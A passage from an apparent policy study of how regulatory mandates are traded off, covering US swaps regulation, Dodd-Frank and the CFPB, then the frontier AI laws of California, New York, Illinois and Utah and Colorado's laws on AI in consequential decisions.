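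Born then retreated. In July the CFTC promised to propose no new swap rules before Congress reconvened in 1999. Eight trade associations called this constructive, but the Treasury wanted more.

That September a hedge fund, Long-Term Capital Management, nearly collapsed. It had built up derivatives with a notional value of $1.25 trillion on less than $5 billion of capital (Born 2011, *Foreword*). The Federal Reserve Bank of New York feared for the whole financial system and organised a rescue by fourteen of the fund's trading partners. Congress still passed a six-month moratorium on CFTC action a few weeks later.

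Born left office in June 1999. Her successor, William Rainer, signed the President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999) with Greenspan, Levitt and Summers. The group unanimously advised Congress to exclude most financial swaps between sophisticated parties from the CFTC's statute. It acknowledged that the market might need regulation later, but White House economist Williams (1999) noted in *PWGFM Report on OTC Derivatives* that the group had not settled who would regulate it.

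Congress largely followed this advice in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which it passed as part of a spending bill in December 2000. The CFTC lost its authority over privately traded financial derivatives between large parties. For energy and metals it kept mainly its powers against fraud and manipulation, and agricultural derivatives still had to trade on exchanges. The Act also preempted state laws against gambling and "bucket shops", firms that take bets on prices without really trading, without replacing those laws with a federal rule. Dealers also escaped the legal risk that Summers had described. According to a guide for the swaps industry, *Analysis of Commodity Exchange Act Legislation* (2001), a contract would now be enforceable even if it failed to meet the conditions of an exemption.

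### Whether a narrower request could have succeeded

Born could hardly have done less than ask questions, but her release covered nearly everything a financial regulator does, from capital to sales practices. A release about record-keeping alone would have looked less threatening. Summers's objection would still have applied, though, because any rule for swaps, however small, implied that they were futures.

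Asking Congress for a new power would have avoided that problem. A statute could have required dealers to report their trades and also declared that swaps were not futures. The industry badly wanted that declaration, so a regulator's allies could have demanded the reporting requirement in exchange. In the bargaining model, a sponsor has some leverage when the industry dislikes the fallback, as it did here. But the Treasury and the Federal Reserve had far more influence over the legislation than the CFTC did, and they offered the industry legal certainty without asking for much in return. At a hearing after the crisis, one member of Congress recalled introducing two amendments to regulate the market, both of which were "roundly and strongly defeated".

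A narrow request succeeded where the large dealers had little at stake. Summers supported letting the CFTC pursue firms that cheated small investors in foreign currency, and the 2000 Act gave it authority over some of them. In 2004, a federal appeals court decided in *CFTC v. Zelener* that a common type of retail currency contract was not a future, so it fell outside this authority. Congress extended the authority to cover such contracts in 2008.

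The agency would probably have lost its authority over the main market even if it had asked for less. Its opponents objected to its claiming any jurisdiction there, and Greenspan saw no need to regulate private deals between professionals at all. Born's promise to wait was about as large a concession as she could make, and it did not prevent the moratorium.

### What the crisis changed

The worldwide market for over-the-counter derivatives grew from $95.2 trillion in notional value at the end of 2000 to a peak of $672.6 trillion in June 2008. The insurer AIG had sold $79 billion of credit default swaps on risky mortgage securities, which obliged it to pay if the securities failed, but it had set aside no reserves for them. The government committed more than $180 billion to prevent AIG's collapse.

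How much the 2000 Act contributed to the crisis is disputed. Stout (2011), in *Derivatives and the Legal Origin of the 2008 Credit Crisis*, blames it above everything else. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called it a key turning point, but Born was a member and the four Republican members dissented. One of them, Peter Wallison, blamed federal housing policy. Even if the CFTC had kept its authority, it might have failed to stop AIG. For the next law, this dispute mattered less than AIG's rescue, which had made the danger plain to almost everyone. Summers later said the old rules for derivatives were "manifestly inadequate" by 2008, and Bill Clinton said he had been wrong to accept his advisers' view.

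The Dodd-Frank Act passed the House by 237 votes to 192 and the Senate by 60 to 39, and President Obama signed it in July 2010. Title VII gave the CFTC authority over most swaps and the SEC authority over those based on single securities. The table compares the CFTC's position under the three sets of rules.

| Subject | 1998 | After the 2000 Act | After Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction over financial swaps | Claimed by the CFTC, denied by other regulators | Almost none between large parties | Explicit, shared with the SEC |
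| Clearing | Barred under the exemption | Allowed | Required for the standard swaps the CFTC names |
| Trading | Private only | Electronic platforms allowed | On an exchange or registered platform for most swaps that must be cleared |
| Reporting | Not required | Not required | Required for all swaps |
| Dealers | No registration with the CFTC as swap dealers | The same | Registration, capital, margin and conduct rules |

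Some industries still won exemptions. The main one, listed in the Congressional Research Service's *The Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act* (2012), frees commercial companies from the clearing and trading rules when they use derivatives to offset ordinary business risks, such as an airline's fuel costs. Regulators could also exempt smaller financial institutions. Exempt trades must still be reported, so the CFTC could monitor them even though it had less power to regulate them. In 2012 the Treasury used its power under the Act to exempt certain currency swaps from clearing as well.

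The large dealers, whose interests Rubin had cited in 1998, did not get an exemption, but they avoided a $19 billion levy on large financial firms. The bill's sponsors removed the levy after Senator Scott Brown, one of three Republicans whose votes the bill needed, objected to it. Bargaining therefore continued after the crisis, but the crisis changed who could bargain for a smaller mandate. Farmers, manufacturers and community banks could still ask for exemptions because few people blamed them for the crash.

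The banks later won back some of what they had lost. Dodd-Frank had ordered them to move certain derivatives out of their federally insured businesses. Congress repealed most of that requirement in December 2014, in language that closely followed a draft by Citigroup. As in 2000, it used a year-end spending bill. In 2012, a federal judge had thrown out the CFTC's limits on speculative positions, and the agency did not complete a replacement until 2020. The CFTC still depends on Congress for its budget each year.

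The central rules on clearing, trading and reporting have lasted. They did not destroy the market, as some opponents of regulation had feared they would. The Bank for International Settlements put the worldwide total at about $600 trillion at the end of 2010 and about $850 trillion in mid-2025. Those figures do not measure how much business left the United States.

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

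One of the worst failures before 2008 involved a power the Federal Reserve already had. Since 1994 it had been able to restrict abusive mortgages from any lender in the country, but it did little despite many warnings about risky loans. Its general counsel, Scott Alvarez, told the inquiry commission that officials believed "the market should take care of policing". Better statutory authority would not have helped, because the Fed did not want to use it.

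Dodd-Frank moved most consumer protection in finance to a new agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which has no other main task. Its mandate is broad, covering mortgages, credit cards, student loans, payday loans and debt collection. Its powers are also strong on paper, since it may write rules, examine companies and sue them over "unfair, deceptive, or abusive" practices. It supervises banks with more than $10 billion in assets and many nonbank lenders.

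Congress tried to protect the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from the pressures that weaken other regulators. It gave the bureau a single director with a five-year term, whom the president could remove only for serious misconduct or neglect. The bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, up to a legal cap, so it does not need Congress to vote on its funding each year. In 2011, 44 Republican senators vowed not to confirm a director until Congress replaced the post with a commission and took control of the budget. The bureau had no confirmed director until 2013, but Congress did not change its leadership structure or funding at that time.

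Car dealers won the best-known exemption. There are dealers in every congressional district, and they argued that they only arranged loans for banks to buy. The Defense Department wanted the CFPB to cover them because some dealers preyed on soldiers. Congress exempted most dealers but not those that keep and collect the loans themselves. It left the exempt dealers to the FTC and gave the FTC an easier procedure for writing rules about them. In 2013 the CFPB tried to reach dealers indirectly by warning the banks that buy their loans about racial discrimination in pricing. Congress cancelled that guidance in 2018. The FTC adopted its own rule against deceptive dealers in January 2024, but an appeals court struck it down a year later because the agency had skipped a preliminary notice. The exemption has therefore left consumers with less protection as well as a different regulator.

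Companies also challenged the bureau's structure. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the president must be able to dismiss the director at will, but it let the bureau continue operating. The decision allowed a president hostile to the bureau to take control of it immediately. In *CFPB v. Community Financial Services Association* (2024), the court upheld the bureau's funding arrangement by seven votes to two. By then, the bureau had, by its own count, obtained around $20 billion for consumers.

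President Trump dismissed Rohit Chopra, the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, in February 2025. The acting director, Russell Vought, told the staff to stop most work and declined the bureau's next payment from the Federal Reserve. In April the bureau tried to dismiss about 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 employees, but lawsuits delayed the dismissals. In July, Congress cut the cap on the bureau's funding from 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation, to 6.5 percent.

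In November 2025 the Justice Department argued that the bureau could not lawfully draw any money, because the Federal Reserve was running at a loss and had no "combined earnings" to share. A federal judge rejected that argument in December, and in January 2026 Vought requested $145 million. Meanwhile, the full federal appeals court in Washington had agreed to reconsider whether the mass dismissals could proceed.

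Independent funding had protected the CFPB from a hostile Congress for about fifteen years, but not from a director who did not want the money. Barkow's warning that formal independence is not enough applies here, although this threat came from the president rather than from industry pressure. Banks and lenders benefited, but some had built their compliance systems around the bureau's rules and did not want all the rules to disappear.

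### Whether a crisis removes the trade-off

The argument that a crisis makes broad authority possible fits the bargaining model and has a plausible mechanism. Voters pay attention to a subject they usually ignore, the companies that caused the damage lose credibility, and officials who opposed regulation change their minds or leave. The law professor John Coffee made a version of this argument in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) and added that regulation weakens again once markets recover and the public loses interest.

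The case of Long-Term Capital Management shows that a near miss may not be enough to bring about new regulation. Its rescue used private money, and few people outside finance lost anything, while the crash of 2008 cost millions of people their homes or jobs. The victims of the drug disasters were just as visible. Party control mattered too. Democrats held the presidency and large majorities in both chambers in 2010, and a Republican Congress would probably have passed a much weaker law after the same crash.

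Roberta Romano, another law professor, objects in *Regulating in the Dark* (2012) that legislators in a crisis act before they understand its causes. She proposes that laws passed in a crisis expire unless Congress renews them. This would correct some mistakes, but it would also let the industry renegotiate the bargain once public anger has faded, as chemical companies are now doing with the EPA's fees.

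The swaps rules are a serious counterexample to the strong form of the claim about narrow mandates. They cover most of a vast market, bind the most powerful firms in it and have been in force for more than a decade. They have probably lasted partly because banks have spent heavily on systems for clearing and reporting, clearing houses earn money from mandatory clearing, and other large economies have adopted similar rules.

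The crisis mostly postponed the trade-off between breadth and strength for the CFPB. The agency got a broad and strong mandate in 2010, and its opponents weakened it in 2025 without repealing that mandate. Most of its legal powers remain in the statute, so a later director could use them again without a new law, but would first have to rebuild the staff on a much smaller budget.

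## Frontier AI laws in California, New York, Illinois and Utah

California's legislators tried to regulate frontier AI before any disaster comparable to the crash that led Congress to regulate swaps. In February 2024 Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047, which covered only the largest models and only catastrophic risk. It was far narrower than the food and drug bill of 1933 or the chemicals law of 1976, but it would have imposed demanding duties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which covers almost the same models but mainly requires companies to publish documents and report accidents. New York and Illinois then passed similar laws, but a similar bill failed in Utah.

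### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations (single calculations by a computer) and cost more than $100 million in computing. It also covered models made by modifying a covered model at great expense. The bill addressed mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also addressed cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and serious crimes by a model acting with little human supervision, if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Other harms of comparable severity were included as well.

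Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, including by sophisticated attackers, and be able to promptly shut down the training and every copy of the model it controlled. It also had to write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check whether staff were following it. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause a critical harm and record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, it could not release the model or use it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance.

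No agency would have approved models in advance, the way the FDA approves medicines. The attorney general would have had to prove a violation in court, but could then have asked for an injunction, damages and punitive damages. For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for repeat violations. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum penalty would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one.

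### The regulator that Wiener cut

Wiener's original bill would also have created a state regulator, the Frontier Model Division. Maginative reported that critics doubted it would have the expertise for such a fast-moving technology. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* proposed to put the Division under a new Board of Frontier Models and let it update the definition of a covered model from 2027.

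On 15 August 2024 Wiener amended the bill to remove the Division. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that the amendments also changed the legal standard for developers' safety duties, and that some people thought the changes weakened the bill but improved its chances in the Assembly. False statements to the authorities would now bring only civil penalties, according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), and the attorney general would still enforce the law.

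The amendments kept the Board, although accounts of them often omit this. The bill that reached Newsom gave it nine members, including experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety and one person from the AI industry. California's Government Operations Agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year by regulation, with the Board's approval, and written binding rules for auditors. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that the earlier text would have given auditors only optional guidance from the Division. The amendments therefore removed the office that would have supervised developers, but they kept rulemaking authority and made this part of the audit requirements stricter.

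The amendments won over one large developer. Anthropic had written in July that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, but it asked for changes to the bill. It later concluded that the amended version would probably do more good than harm. Most of the industry remained opposed:

- OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter of opposition on 21 August, six days after the amendments, and stressed its support for federal regulation. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, warned that the bill threatened California's position as the world leader in AI, according to ANSA's *OpenAI opposes California AI bill* (2024).
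- Meta, Microsoft and Google had already sent lawmakers long letters against the bill, which The Markup (2024) found said little about its protections for whistleblowers.
- TechNet, a trade group, opposed it too. The Nation (2024) pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all belonged to TechNet, as did Amazon, Apple and Meta.

Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, supported the bill. So did about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).

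In Congress, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged on 19 August that Wiener had improved the bill but still saw "substantial problems" in its basic design. The concessions may not have been needed to get the bill through the California legislature, where it passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. After those votes, only the governor could still block it.

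### Too narrow and too strict

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that the state had no role in matters of national security. His first objection was that the bill covered too few models. He wrote that by "focusing only on the most expensive and large-scale models", it could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous.

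He also thought the bill covered too much of what large models do, because it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) reported both complaints, though its headline mentions only the second. The complaints are consistent because both rest on the idea that size is a poor measure of danger. A law that met them would have covered small models with dangerous abilities and set looser requirements for large models in harmless uses. Colorado's broader law, which its governor had signed four months earlier, took roughly the approach of judging AI by its use.

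Newsom's third complaint was that the bill was not based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing. His message doesn't show whether opponents had persuaded him of this or he was using the argument to gain time. Either way, Wiener could act on the complaint. Newsom appointed a group of experts to study frontier models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. They published their report in June 2025, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 to carry out some of its recommendations.

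### How SB 53 differs

The table compares the bill Newsom vetoed with the one he signed on 29 September 2025, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost, plus some modified versions | Over 10^26 operations, counting later modifications by the developer |
| Firms | Developers of covered models and operators of large computing clusters | All frontier developers, with most duties only for those above $500 million in yearly revenue |
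| Before training | Cybersecurity, shutdown capability and a safety protocol | No separate duties |
| Release | Forbidden if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | Allowed once the developer publishes a report on the model |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down the model | No requirement |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None, though large developers must describe their use of outside evaluators |
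| Liability | Attorney general may seek damages, punitive damages and injunctions | Attorney general may seek civil penalties |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training computation, then 30 percent, for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days |
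| Regulator | Board of Frontier Models, with yearly updates to thresholds by regulation | No new regulator; the Department of Technology advises the legislature on definitions |

If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, SB 53 requires the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Office of Emergency Services, which normally coordinates the state's response to fires and earthquakes, also receives confidential summaries, usually every three months, of the risks from models that large developers use internally. This is one of the law's more useful provisions because a dangerous model might do harm before its release.

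SB 53 requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, decide whether their precautions are adequate and protect their models from theft. Developers choose the content, but the attorney general can seek a penalty if they do not follow it. The law therefore makes a voluntary safety policy enforceable. Most large developers already had such policies, which made the law easier for them to accept.

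SB 53 did not answer Newsom's first complaint. It kept the 10^26 threshold and reserved its main duties for very rich companies, so a small firm with a dangerous specialised model is not covered at all. The legislature acknowledged in the Act that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that "additional legislation may be needed". Newsom signed it anyway, either because the experts' report had reassured him or because the burden on developers had troubled him more than the gap in coverage. The second seems more likely, because the burden changed most.

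Trading breadth for strength therefore worked poorly in California. SB 1047 was already narrow, but the governor still would not accept its strong powers, and Wiener got his law by giving them up. This fits the worry that exempting small firms leaves a bill facing its most powerful opponents, although Anthropic's support shows that the large firms were not united.

### The last cuts

By the summer of 2025, the bill included most of the experts' report. Under the July version, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), incident reports went to the attorney general, whose office could also update the definition of a large developer. Developers had to disclose whether they had a shutdown capability but were not required to have one. The committee added yearly independent audits, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to develop, and presented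 them as a way to carry out the experts' advice on outside assessment.

Wiener removed the audits in early September. He also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, withdrew the attorney general's power to make rules and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second analysis, also called *SB 53* (2025). The committee attributed the changes to opponents' concerns. The audits had come from the committee's reading of the experts' report, so Wiener probably didn't drop them for lack of evidence.

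A small change to a definition could matter as much as the audits. The July version required developers to report any unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The final law requires a report only if the access results in death or injury. If a foreign government stole a frontier model, that clause would not require the developer to tell California unless someone had already been hurt. However, the final law lowered the threshold for a catastrophic risk from more than 100 people threatened with death or serious injury to more than 50.

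The loss of rulemaking authority makes later corrections harder. As training becomes more efficient, models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations may become dangerous. Under SB 1047, an agency could have lowered the threshold. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can recommend a change each year from 2027, but only the legislature can make it. The Office of Emergency Services has one narrow rulemaking power: it may accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of the state's if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent.

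Anthropic supported SB 53. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless amended. The committee warned, however, that some groups had not had time to respond to the latest cuts to the bill. In August OpenAI had written to Newsom asking California to accept companies' commitments under federal or European arrangements as compliance with its own rules. The law's clause on federal reporting rules meets a small part of that request. After Newsom signed the law, OpenAI and Meta commented favourably on it, which neither had done for SB 1047.

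The final Senate vote was 29 to 8, almost identical to the vote on the earlier bill (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). SB 53 is decent evidence for the weak form of the claim, that concessions raise a bill's odds of becoming law, because the same governor rejected the demanding version and signed the mild one. But in the year between the two bills, the experts' report also came out, models became more capable, and some members of Congress tried to block state AI laws. Wiener also made so many cuts at once that nobody can tell which ones Newsom needed, and he might have signed a version that required audits starting in 2030.

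### What the law has produced

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and its most visible result so far is the frameworks that companies have published on their websites. Their quality varies a lot. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, calls xAI's framework "barebones" and says it covers the company's precautions only in cursory and general terms (Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*). Elon Musk, who runs xAI, often warns in public that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and he backed the much stricter SB 1047. Bullock thinks xAI's framework is still enough to comply with SB 53, and he sees no realistic way to use the law to make xAI provide as much detail as its competitors usually do.

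SB 53's design may encourage vague frameworks. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for breaking a promise in its framework, so making fewer promises reduces its risk. The law also forbids materially false statements, but a framework can leave out detail without saying anything false. SB 1047 would have required a protocol clear enough for a third party to check, and an auditor to check it.

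Bullock's judgment concerns one company, and he considers the law's light touch a good thing overall. The reports that would show whether the law has uncovered anything more important are confidential. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming companies, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. The law's whistleblower protections are also narrower than Wiener first intended. They cover employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents, while SB 1047 also covered other employees and contractors.

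### New York's governor rewrites the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, while SB 53 was still in California's Assembly. That version was closer to SB 1047. It barred large developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It defined large developers by how much they had spent on computing.

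New York governors often negotiate changes to a bill after it passes. The governor agrees to sign if legislators promise to amend the new law in their next session, and can veto the bill if they refuse. Kathy Hochul used this custom to replace much of the RAISE Act with language from SB 53. She signed it in December 2025, and the legislature passed the agreed amendments in 2026. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases, applied the main duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

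Hochul could both write the terms and veto the bill, so it is not surprising that the result moved so far towards the version California's governor had already accepted. But legislators kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California. The agreement also created an office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, to oversee developers.

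This office gives New York authority that California lacks. The department may issue regulations under the Act, and large developers must keep their ownership and business filings with the state up to date, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. Bullock thinks the department could in theory use its authority to demand more informative frameworks. But he doubts, for practical and constitutional reasons, that a state financial regulator could supervise software companies in California as rigorously as a federal agency could. The department has some relevant experience, since it already writes cybersecurity rules for banks. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it is not yet clear how far the department will use its authority.

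### Audits return in Illinois

In July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which includes the audit requirement that Wiener had given up in California. Large frontier developers will have to hire independent auditors from 2028, two years earlier than under the abandoned California clause. The three laws share most of their definitions and their requirements for public frameworks, but they differ on several points that affect their strength.

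| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty for a repeat violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Independent audits | None | None | From 2028 |
| Rulemaking authority | Only to recognise federal reporting rules | Department of Financial Services | None stated in the Act |

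The last row is the basis of Bullock's criticism. The Act requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" and to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, but these terms are vague in a profession that barely exists. Because the Act does not explicitly give any agency the power to write rules, no official can readily say what a competent auditor must know or what an audit must include. The developer also chooses and pays its auditor. Bullock expects auditors to compete by being undemanding, until the main thing deterring a developer from hiring one who approves everything is the risk of being sued after an accident.

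He considers the audit clauses well designed and does not blame their drafters. In his view, the state lacks the capacity to run a complicated technical programme for companies based elsewhere, so a rulemaking clause alone would not have solved the problem. This is a fair point, but the clause would still have helped. Even a small agency with little knowledge of AI could forbid auditors to sell other services to the companies they audit. California's SB 1047 included the power to make such rules.

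Two California bills also concern auditing. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, proposed letting the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have given developers a defence in some lawsuits over injuries or damage. AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed in its 2025 form to register AI auditors with the state and let the public report their misconduct. Neither proposal required developers to hire an auditor. Both could make audits more credible, but SB 813 as introduced would have given companies legal protection in exchange for voluntary oversight. In the FDA's case, by contrast, Congress added compulsory powers to a weak law.

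Other states provide better evidence that a narrow law can grow. New York added rulemaking authority to the Californian model within three months, and Illinois added audits within ten, whereas Congress took thirty-two years to replace the Food and Drugs Act of 1906. Both states strengthened the model without widening its scope. Their main duties still apply only to the largest developers and to catastrophic risk, so they don't cover smaller companies with dangerous models. Congress could also stop this growth suddenly by displacing the state laws.

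### The Utah bill that no amendment could save

Utah's HB 286 was nearly as narrow as SB 53. Its author, Representative Doug Fiefia, is a Republican who once worked in sales at Google. The bill used the same 10^26 threshold and put the heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year. These developers would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents to the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within 15 days. Large developers would also have needed a child protection plan if their chatbots had a million monthly users and children could be expected to use them. Whistleblowers could have sued (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)).

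A Utah House committee approved HB 286 without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate.

The White House has no formal vote on a state bill, but Republicans controlled the Utah Senate and had good reason to avoid a fight with a Republican president. In the bargaining model, the administration resembles a veto holder who wants a breadth of 0 when the fallback is also 0. She loses nothing if the bill fails, so she would not accept even a narrower version. Wiener could bargain with Newsom because Newsom wanted some law on catastrophic risk. Fiefia had no similar opening with the administration, which objected to any state regulation.

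The letter may not have caused the bill to fail. State senators may have had other objections, and the child protection plan made HB 286 slightly broader than SB 53. Even so, the failure is evidence against any confident version of the weak claim, because the bill imposed modest duties, covered few companies and had a sponsor from the majority party. The letter does not seem to have hurt Fiefia with Republican voters. In June he beat a sitting senator, Dan McCay, by 69.5 percent to 30.5 percent in a state Senate primary, although the result may have had little to do with AI.

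## General AI laws in Colorado and Connecticut

Four months before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Governor Jared Polis of Colorado signed a law that covered far more companies. It applied to almost any business in the state that used AI to help decide who got a job, a home or a loan, however small the model. The legislature replaced it two years later, before it took effect. Connecticut passed a long AI law in 2026, a year after its governor stopped a more ambitious bill.

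### What Colorado required in 2024

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made a consequential decision about a Colorado resident or were a substantial factor in making one. These were decisions about education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. The bill as introduced would also have regulated general-purpose models and required machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, but legislators removed those parts before passing it.

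The Act covered many industries but mainly addressed one harm, algorithmic discrimination. It defined this as unlawful treatment or impact that disfavours people because of race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait. Developers, who make AI systems, and deployers, who use them, had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable risks of such discrimination.

Suppose an employer with 200 staff bought software to rank job applicants. The developer would have had to give the employer documents on the software's training data, its limits and its testing for bias. If the developer learned that the software had probably discriminated, it would have had 90 days to tell the state attorney general and its known customers. The employer would have needed a risk management programme and a yearly impact assessment, and would have had to tell applicants about the software before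 deciding on their applications. A rejected applicant could have demanded the main reasons for the rejection, corrected wrong data and appealed, with human review if that was technically feasible. Employers with fewer than 50 staff could have avoided the programme and the assessments under certain conditions.

Only Colorado's attorney general could enforce the Act, with penalties of $20,000 per violation, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. He could also write rules and demand to see companies' assessments. But nobody needed the state's approval to sell or use a system, and a company that found and fixed its own violation had a defence if it also followed a recognised risk standard. The Act was much weaker than drug review, although it required more of ordinary businesses than any other state AI law of its time.

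### Reservations, delays and lawsuits

The bill passed four weeks after its introduction. Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reported that industry groups, including the Consumer Technology Association, urged Polis to reject it. He signed it on 17 May 2024 but sent legislators a letter listing his reservations. He worried about the law's effect on a growing industry and about a "patchwork" of state rules, according to The Colorado Sun (2024). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, quotes his complaint that the law regulated the results of using AI "regardless of intent". He also asked Congress to preempt state laws like the one he was signing. The R Street Institute's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates* called this request perhaps the most remarkable part of his statement.

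Governor Polis disliked the bill but signed it instead of vetoing it. Its duties were not due to start until February 2026, which gave opponents more than twenty months to change it. Within weeks of the signing, state leaders promised a revision after local businesses complained that the definition of AI was too broad. Attempts to amend the Act failed in 2025, and legislators postponed its start to 30 June 2026.

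In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the Act, arguing among other things that it unconstitutionally regulated commerce outside Colorado. About two weeks later the Justice Department, which had recently set up a task force against state AI laws under a presidential order, moved to join the suit. It argued that the Act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended differences in outcomes between races and sexes. It also objected to the Act's exception for AI used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

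*Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that on 27 April a federal court issued a temporary restraining order blocking enforcement of the Act while the case continued. Attorney General Phil Weiser, the Act's only enforcer, was already sceptical of it, according to the law firm Jenner & Block. Colorado rewrote the law before any court had ruled on the constitutional claims.

### What the replacement kept

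Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader, sponsored both the 2024 Act and its replacement. He introduced the new bill on 1 May 2026. The House passed it 57 to 6 on 9 May (PPC Land, 2026), and Polis signed it on 14 May. Rodriguez said his earlier law "was pretty aggressive", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

The table compares the 2024 Act with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

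| Subject | 2024 Act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Education, jobs, lending, government services, health care, housing, insurance, legal services | The same fields without legal services, and with a wide exemption for health-care providers and health insurers |
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | No separate duty; existing discrimination law applies |
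| Risk programme and yearly impact assessment | Required of most deployers | Not required |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Not required |
| Developer's documents for deployers | Uses, data, limits, and tests for bias | Uses, data, limits and instructions |
| Notice before a decision | Directly to the person where possible | A prominent public notice is enough |
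| Explanation of an adverse decision | The main reasons and the AI's role | The decision and the AI's role, within 30 days |
| Correction of wrong data | Required | Required |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the violation, until 2030 |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) calls the new law narrower, while Morrison Foerster (2026) says it "retains broad applicability". Morrison Foerster's description is closer if breadth means the number of firms and decisions covered, because Colorado weakened the law more than it reduced its coverage. The new law no longer covers much of health care, but it also dropped an exemption for banks whose regulators had equivalent rules.

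The biggest loss is that the law no longer requires anyone to look for discrimination. In the hiring example, the employer can use the ranking software for years without checking whether it marks down older applicants. A rejected applicant would learn that software played a part, but would have to suspect bias and then pursue a claim under older laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center said the replacement law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

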